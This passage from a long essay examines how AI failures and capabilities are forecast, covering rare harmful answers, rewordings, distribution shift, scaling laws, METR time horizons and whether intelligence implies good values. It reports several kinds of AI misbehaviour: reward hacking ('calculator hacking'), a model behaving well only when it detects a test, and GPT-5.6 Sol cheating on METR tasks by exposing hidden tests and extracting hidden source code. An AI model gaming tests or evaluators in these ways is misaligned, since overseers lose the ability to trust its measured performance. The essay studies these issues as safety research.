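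Importance sampling works only if it can find some failures, which is not always possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can work back to the input. Finding an input that produces a particular code would take impractically long, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. For this reason, Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolating from a model's internal state, even though it performed worse than importance sampling in their experiments.

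### The same question in other words

A precise estimate of the probability that one query produces a harmful answer may not apply when the next user asks the same thing in different words. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the worst of the 25 rewordings raised it from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

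Choosing the highest of 25 estimates also selects for estimation error, but most of the effect remained in fresh samples. For 100 of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered each wording 100 times. It gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

A tester who uses one wording per request therefore samples very little of the variation that users will supply. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating p for many queries and using the whole distribution. If F(t) is the share of test queries with a p of at most t, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds t is

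1 − F(t)ⁿ

They tested this by randomly assigning 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment, and the predictions were reliable. But the test was easy because, with 25 rewordings per request, a random split puts almost every request in both sets, so the "unseen" queries were new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also does not extrapolate. For any t above the highest p in the test set, F(t) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however large n is. To estimate the chance of exceeding such a t, a developer would still need something like Jones and colleagues' line.

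### When deployment differs from the test

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens under distribution shift, when the conditions that produced the data differ from those of the prediction.

If no kind of query becomes more than three times as common after release, and the model answers each kind as it did before, the overall failure rate can at most triple. The rate can rise much more if users start sending kinds of query that were absent from the test or extremely rare in it. Suppose one query in 10 million uses a trick that defeats the model's safeguards. If somebody publishes the trick and one query in 1,000 then uses it, those failures become 10,000 times as common, although the overall mix of queries hardly changes. Wu and Hilton give adversarial users as a main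 reason to care about inputs too rare to appear in training.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI measured the effect of distribution shift in ordinary use. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers and in real conversations after release. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

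Most of the forecasts for three GPT-5-series releases were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. That accuracy is good for behaviour this rare, but much of it may reflect how little the rates change between releases. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in only 11 of 20 categories. Forecasts are more useful when rates do change, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half.

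The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from after the release of GPT-5.4. These had the right users and queries, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main source of error for calculator hacking and most of the other large misses, because it did not fully reproduce the conditions in which the model worked, such as the responses of its tools. The queries had shifted only modestly between models, and with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

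This matters more for agents, which take many actions through tools and depend on files, websites and programs that a test must imitate. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating agents' tools, but consider making the simulations realistic a central challenge.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Models in the GPT-5 series identified replayed conversations as tests much less often than they did traditional safety tests, and at a rate close to that for real conversations. Wu and Hilton also discuss the extreme case of a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of being tested. Testing such a model on more queries of the kind it recognises would not show how it behaves elsewhere.

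Replaying conversations makes a test more representative, but replay alone is unlikely to reveal the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations has only about a 1% chance of appearing among 1.3 million. Developers could extrapolate from the highest scores on replayed conversations to estimate how often such failures would occur with ordinary users, but this would not help much against people who invent new attacks after release.

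Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep tracking the highest elicitation probabilities once a model is in use. If these probabilities gradually rise, the developer can update the forecast and act before a failure occurs. The developer would get no such warning of a new attack that works on the first attempt.

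## Predicting larger AI models from smaller ones

A developer can better estimate how often a finished language model misbehaves by testing it on more queries, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Forecasts of what next year's models will be able to do extrapolate beyond every system built so far, using data from a few dozen earlier models at most. A handful of companies made most of those models from much the same text and with similar methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. Further tests of old models would make the past trend clearer but would not show whether it continues.

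### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. As developers spend more computing on training, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and b is negative. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable.

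OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early test of this formula. OpenAI fitted it to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The company then very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results.

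The loss changes slowly with compute, so a small error in the estimated rate has little effect on the prediction, even when extrapolating over a factor of 10,000. As an invented example, suppose c is 1, the largest of the small models has a loss of 2, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the loss above c. Four such increases bring the loss down to 1.41. If the true reduction per step is 19% or 21%, the result is 1.43 or 1.39. The loss is also an average over many tokens, so it has little of the sampling noise that makes extremes hard to estimate.

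OpenAI had also worked to make the curve predictable. Very large runs are too expensive for much trial and error, so the company developed training methods that behave consistently at different sizes. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about a future model trained in a new way.

### The same loss, different abilities

People mostly care about a model's loss because they want to know what the model can do, such as write working software or explain a medical result. Researchers call these abilities downstream performance.

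In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of successive models after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although almost three years separate them. Over the same period, the length of programming task that OpenAI's models could complete rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to figures in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to later stages of training and to models that reason at length before answering. (The two losses may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens in between.)

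Loss predicts a model's abilities better when the models being compared differ in fewer other ways. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research in which models with the same loss had the same abilities, even when they differed in size and design, as long as their pretraining data were the same. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites other work in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently. A company comparing two sizes of one design can rely on loss much more than an outsider comparing models from different companies and years.

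Someone who could perfectly forecast a larger model's loss would still not know which abilities the model would have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's graph.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if they were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, models of increasing size scored close to zero until one suddenly did well. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted continued failure.

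Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
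|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models get larger, the first column can rise steadily while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. The 50% model would usually score zero on a 100-question test, even though it has already made some progress. Scoring individual tokens, or using many more questions, would reveal that progress.

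This explains some sudden abilities but doesn't make them easy to forecast. A user who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct digits out of ten, so the second column is what matters in practice, and small errors in the first column become large errors in the second. If a forecast of 90% per token is off by two percentage points in either direction, the success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 43%. *Small-Scale Experiments* also concludes that choosing the measure carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it.

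Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer and colleagues' *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models assign to wrong options. Suppose a small model assigns 20% to the right option and 15% to each wrong one, while a larger model assigns 30% to the right option but 35% to one of the wrong ones. The score on this question drops from one to zero, even though the right option's probability rose. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of every option, right and wrong, changes with model size.

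### Trends that bend or reverse

Some abilities get worse as models grow. Ian McKenzie and colleagues collected examples in 2023. In one, the model must finish a famous quotation with a different last word, and larger models more often recite the original because they have memorised it better.

The decline can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

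*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how common regular trends are by reanalysing existing data on the relation between pretraining loss and task performance. If the usual scaling laws hold, this relation should be a straight line after a suitable transformation, but it was close to one in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also completely alter the trend.

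The other 61% may still be predictable, since a regular curve can fail a test for straight lines. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of fitting a fixed formula, to continue the curve from a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error in accuracy was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. It also worked on families of models and tasks that were not in its training data. But it was trained only on openly published models and needs the early part of each accuracy curve, so these results do not show that anyone can predict the abilities of a model several times larger than today's best.

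*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute, rather than the average. This is useful to a developer who expects to use good methods, but it is difficult to estimate, as other extremes are, because it depends on the few best models at each size.

Most of this research uses fairly simple tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that researchers had not tried the earlier methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which are closer to what people want from new models.

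### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known trend in AI. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the model takes, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a human would.

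METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that tracks the results, explains how the measurement works. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

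P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

where h is the horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting it to 80% instead gives a length of h × 4^(−1/k).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A logistic curve through these two values has a k of about 0.58 and would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That figure reflects the assumed shape of the logistic curve's tail more than the model's ability. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

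A horizon also averages over very uneven abilities. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

### Three doubling times from one series

Lee gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. For o1, released in December 2024, it was 40 minutes, and for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was 12 hours. On a logarithmic scale these points lie near a rising straight line, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time depends on where the line starts.

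METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The last two columns below show each rate projected two years ahead from a 16-hour horizon, assuming a 40-hour working week.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 5 working weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 19 working weeks |
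| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold | more than 2 working years |

Each starting date is defensible. A longer series has more data, but models from 2019 could barely write a line of working code, and companies have since changed how they train models. The shortest series is the most relevant to current methods but has the fewest models.

The choice of tasks matters almost as much. For models since 2024, the old task set gave a doubling time of 109 days instead of 89, which would reduce the growth over two years from about 300-fold to about 100-fold. Ordinary sampling error adds to this. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later fit for models since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days and a confidence interval from 104 to 158. The two ends of that interval mean growth of 130-fold and 25-fold. (METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the January figures are no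 longer exact.)

METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because the data show no slowdown and tiny changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but they don't show that no ceiling exists. Sea levels and temperatures present the same difficulty, since a record provides almost no information about a limit it has not approached.

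### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. METR has been running out of tasks that the best models can't do. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged task set "nearly saturated". By April, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. He quotes METR's David Rein as warning, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

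In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of five such tasks, the share it solves has a standard error of 22 percentage points. If its success rate falls as slowly with task length as Opus 4.5's, that error changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about five. Trying each task six times helps only a little, because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. METR warns on its tracker that all measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

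The times for the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 long tasks in January and relied on estimates for the others. If the estimates for long tasks were twice the true length and those for short tasks were right, a true doubling time of about 101 days would look like 89 days when measured over two years.

Cheating caused a different problem when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. The *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports a higher detected rate of cheating than for any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model's interim submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.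 The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

Longer tasks could reduce the sampling error, although they would not settle how to score cheating. METR released a new version of the plot with its 20 November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

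### Which errors change the trend

Many errors in the time horizons hardly affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

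The reason is that if every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic plot moves up but keeps its slope. Dutch researchers could take the shape of the storm-surge tail from imperfect simulations for the same reason. At 131 days per doubling, even a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those people would have finished the hard tasks faster than the people who did the easy tasks could have, making the hard tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it is.

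*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection. Because METR assumes a logistic curve, each additional task that a new model solves multiplies the estimated horizon, so a steady rise in the share of tasks solved appears as exponential growth. METR also tends to add models that it expects to advance the frontier. The objection is partly right, and it makes the straight line on the logarithmic plot less remarkable than it looks. But the formula doesn't guarantee that new models will keep solving more tasks, or that they will do so at a steady pace.

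### From test tasks to real work

A trend that is accurate for METR's tasks may still be a poor guide to real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the tasks as contrived and the human testers as a small, biased sample. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes automatic marking, no other people or agents, and little penalty for mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low standard. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This supports the trend, but it doesn't show that a 50% horizon measures dependable work.

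OpenAI and Google have now published how often their models complete real work tasks of different lengths inside the two companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

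Those estimates are extrapolations based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one number. They are correct only if a five-point increase in ECI still doubles the 80% horizon, as it did among the models METR had measured. Part of the gap also arises because the people METR timed did not know the projects they worked on. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even with the full factor of ten, the benchmarks would still exaggerate by three to four times.

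A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast by five doublings, or less than two years at 131 days each. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. But four months is a short time, and the tasks may have changed along with the models. Researchers who trust a new model more are likely to give it harder or vaguer work, which would hide some of the improvement. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would separate improvements in the models from changes in the tasks.

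### A faster trend at Anthropic

Extrapolations become much more extreme if progress is accelerating. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, they found that scores on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

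If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it grows 48-fold in two years. If it starts at that rate but the rate itself doubles every year, it doubles about 12 times in two years and grows more than 4,000-fold. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). According to the same article, even people who worry about such risks mostly expect the worst of them in a few years rather than a few months.

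The evidence for an acceleration depends heavily on the latest models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to normal would look like an acceleration, just as a return to normal after a world war can look like a trend toward peace.

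Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. The cause matters for a forecast because spending cannot keep doubling forever.

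METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the acceleration strong evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments is not yet preventing AI from speeding up research, though he adds that it could still become a limit later.

### How far the trend can carry a forecast

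People who trust the trends point out that doubters have often been wrong. When METR published its first results in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached roughly two and a half hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5 hours. Extending the trend gave a forecast that was too low, but closer than a forecast that the trend would flatten.

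Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Davidson acknowledged that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. Other forecasts have been too high. The original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, predicted that models would by now complete tasks several months long. Naam estimates that this is more than 100 times the length of the tasks they manage in real research.

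The trend also appears on more than one measure. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons differed widely. Marcus, a sceptic, notes that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the broader ECI. This agreement makes it unlikely that the growth is an accident of one set of tasks. But the measures are far from independent, because they test many of the same models, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check, where reinforcement learning works best. Slower progress in training methods would affect them all at once, and none of them would reveal a model's lack of judgement.

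Past regularity is most useful for short forecasts about similar tasks. Over six months, METR's three doubling times imply growth of about 1.9-fold, 2.6-fold and 4.1-fold, so someone planning for the next round of models can use any of them without a serious error. Over two years, the highest projection is more than 20 times the lowest. The usual formula for regression error would understate the uncertainty because it assumes that the trend stays linear.

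A longer forecast requires a reason to expect the trend to continue. OpenAI could predict the result of a planned run because its loss curve relates performance to compute, which the company controls. METR's line plots performance against date, but time alone does not improve a model. The line has risen because companies kept buying more computers, hiring researchers and finding better methods. If they pause training or run short of money, the horizon will fall below the line, even if the line fitted earlier models well.

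## From intelligent people to superintelligent machines

Even if we correctly predict what future AI models will be able to do, we still have to predict how they will behave. More intelligent people commit fewer crimes on average, vote more often and are more likely to give to charity. One hopeful argument is that a machine far more intelligent than any person should therefore behave very well.

The argument cannot be tested on a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, because none exists. It therefore extrapolates twice, from ordinary people to intelligence beyond that of the cleverest person who ever lived, and from people to machines.

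The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and turns all matter, including people, into them.

### Why intelligence might improve goals

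The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), accepts that such a machine is possible. But he thinks a very intelligent mind with such goals is unusual, and that somebody normally has to work to separate intelligence and goals that far. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a play on the orthogonality thesis, because "orthogonal" means at right angles.

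Aaronson's main reason is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening people's empathy and helping to end slavery. In the usual story, the paperclip machine learns more moral philosophy than any human so that it can deceive people better, yet never uses it to question its own goal. Aaronson acknowledges that this is possible but denies "that it's trivial."

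He also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that most first-rate scientists despised Nazism, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions, and that the Allies won partly because the better side attracted the cleverer people. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Nazis dismissed and persecuted Jewish scientists. Many of the physicists who worked for the Allies had therefore been forced to leave, regardless of their moral insight.

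Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal, from human-like general intelligence. They argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which a chess program has, but that the fear of a superintelligence escaping human control depends on the machine having general intelligence. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and change them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with better general intelligence than ours could not reconsider its goals too.

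### Crime, voting and charity

Many studies have linked higher IQ to less criminal behaviour. Wright's *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, puts the correlation at about −0.20, and a study of 4,552 Danish men found −0.19. Most studies that rely on self-reported crime also find a link, but it is somewhat weaker than in official records, perhaps because more intelligent offenders are better at avoiding arrest.

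The largest study of violence, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), compared the conscription test scores of 700,514 Swedish men with their convictions for violent crime up to 2009. Among the full brothers in the study, the 6.6% with such a conviction averaged 3.9 on the test's nine-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the others. The difference is about 0.7 SD, but it corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.18 because so few men had a conviction.

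Frisell and colleagues fitted a probit model, which treats a conviction as a sign that an underlying tendency has crossed a threshold. The coefficient was −0.19 per point of ability. This coefficient and the overall rate imply that about 20% of men in the lowest band had a violent conviction, compared with 6% in the middle band and 1% in the highest.

Some of this difference comes from family background. When Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers, the coefficient shrank to −0.10. Test error alone would also shrink it in this comparison, but only to between −0.14 and −0.17 at plausible levels of test reliability. So roughly 60% to 70% of the link remains after allowing for family background and test error. Brothers also differ in ways other than ability, so the remaining link may not be causal.

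More intelligent people also do more good by some measures. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) used Swedish registers covering 1.2 million people and found strong positive links between cognitive ability and giving to charity, voting and owning an eco-friendly car. The links remained strong within pairs of twins. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* describes a theory that people are generous because they miscalculate how much they give up. If so, we would expect more intelligent people to give less, so the findings count against this theory.

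### What the trend predicts at +4 SD

Suppose that good conduct is a single Gaussian quantity and correlates with intelligence at 0.2. Because of regression to the mean, a person at +4 SD in intelligence has an expected conduct of only +0.8 SD. Individual conduct scatters around this value with an SD of 0.98. Such a person behaves worse than average if their conduct falls more than 0.8/0.98, or 0.82, of these SDs below the expected value, which has a probability of about 21%.

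| Intelligence | Expected conduct | Chance of below-average conduct | Chance of conduct below −2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | +0.2 SD | 42% | 1.2% |
| +2 SD | +0.4 SD | 34% | 0.7% |
| +4 SD | +0.8 SD | 21% | 0.2% |
| +10 SD | +2.0 SD | 2% | 0.002% |

So even if the trend continues unchanged, about one in five people at +4 SD behave worse than average. About one in 470 of them are among the worst-behaved 2% of the population, and they can do more damage than others in that group. Aaronson himself says the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons.

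A correlation of 0.2 may be too low, because convictions are a crude yes-or-no measure and this weakens the correlation. In Frisell and colleagues' model, the correlation between ability and the underlying tendency is about −0.34. With that correlation, the share of people at +4 SD who behave worse than average falls to 7%.

The last row of the table is the one that matters for a superintelligence. It is reassuring only if the line continues to +10 SD, where there are no humans to measure. Developers may also run millions of copies of the same model. If that model has bad goals, so do all its copies, and the good behaviour of an average machine would not protect us from them.

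### Too few people at the top

In a Gaussian population, only about 22 of the 700,514 men in Frisell and colleagues' sample would be above +4 SD. The nine-point scale puts them in the same top band as about 28,000 others. Even a finer test would not help much, because if none of the 22 had a violent conviction, the true rate at that level could still be as high as 13%, about twice the rate among all the full brothers.

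Extending the fitted curve to +4 SD gives a conviction rate of about 0.1%. If the slope between brothers is correct and the rate at average ability stays the same, the rate at +4 SD is about 0.8%. A group of 22 men would probably have no convictions under either curve, so the data could not distinguish them.

Studies also differ on the shape of the relation between intelligence and crime. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz et al., 2015) examined Finnish men born in 1987 and found a mostly straight line, with some signs of a bend at the very lowest and very highest ability. *Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015) reports that among the 21,513 men in the study, those in the bottom three of nine ability bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as those in the top three. It also notes a slight rise in crime among the most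 intelligent.

That rise could be chance, because few men in the top band commit crimes. A commenter on Thompson's post points out that the sample also omits men who chose civilian service or had an exemption, because the army tests conscripts after they begin their service. In *What is the effect of IQ on offending?* (2013), Daniel Mears and Joshua Cochran found less offending at both low and high IQ in American survey data. They warn that statistical methods may be unable to separate the effect of IQ from that of social class.

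Researchers who look for very gifted people in high-IQ societies or elite universities won't get a random sample. A university is less likely to admit someone with a criminal record, and people who join a society for the gifted may differ from equally clever people who don't. Aaronson's wartime physicists probably included people near +4 SD, but he picked them for their fame, and they all faced the same war.

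### Causes that a machine may not share

Better data on brilliant people would still cover only people. The correlation between intelligence and good conduct has causes, and it may disappear in machines that lack them.

According to Wright, the most widely accepted explanation for the link between low IQ and crime is that children who do badly in class become frustrated, lose their attachment to school and are then more likely to break the law. Another is that children with weak verbal skills have more trouble learning social rules from adults. In a study of 430 boys in Pittsburgh, the correlation between IQ and delinquency was −0.33 for verbal IQ but only −0.06 for non-verbal IQ. Both explanations are about how children grow up, and a language model has no childhood, so neither gives much reason to expect the same link in machines.

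Genes may affect both intelligence and crime. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal History* reports that, among more than a million Swedish men, the sons of men with criminal records had lower cognitive ability on average. The researchers attributed this to genes that fathers and sons share, not to the fathers' behaviour. If the correlation between intelligence and crime comes from human genes, it gives no information about a mind without them.

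Intelligent people may also behave well because they fear punishment. They can see that prison would end their careers, and they usually have more to lose. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider such instrumental motives as one of three ways intelligence might lead to good conduct. A machine powerful enough to escape punishment would lose this reason to behave well, so more intelligence could make its conduct worse.

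Evolution also gave humans social motives. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom's remark that an intelligent social species might care about loyalty and reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating intelligence from values, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, which makes intelligence "inherently value-laden". But even if that is true of all evolved minds, those values are the organism's own survival and flourishing.

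Language models may inherit some human motives because they learn from human writing. The hopeful argument therefore fits them better than it fits a machine that learned only from chess. But human writing contains plenty of deceit and cruelty, and a model can learn to describe loyalty without being loyal.

### Lawful conduct and good values

A clean criminal record is a poor measure of good values. A selfish person can obey the law out of caution, and a clever one can do harm that is legal or hard to detect. Wright notes that intelligent people may have more opportunities for white-collar crime, which the figures for violence don't include.

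Cleverer people tend to earn more, so they can more easily afford to give to charity and buy eco-friendly cars. Voting costs little, so it is a better sign of public spirit. But it is still very different from what people would want from a superintelligence, which would have to treat them well when it could easily overpower them.

Research on personality comes closer to measuring values. The dark triad consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends). All three involve disregard for other people's well-being. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and any of these traits, except for a small negative correlation with the part of psychopathy that covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

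These results suggest that cleverer people break the law less because they have better self-control or better options, rather than because they care more about others. If so, their lower crime rate gives little reason to expect a superintelligence to have good values. Personality questionnaires are imperfect, though, and clever people may be better at hiding unpleasant traits in them.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

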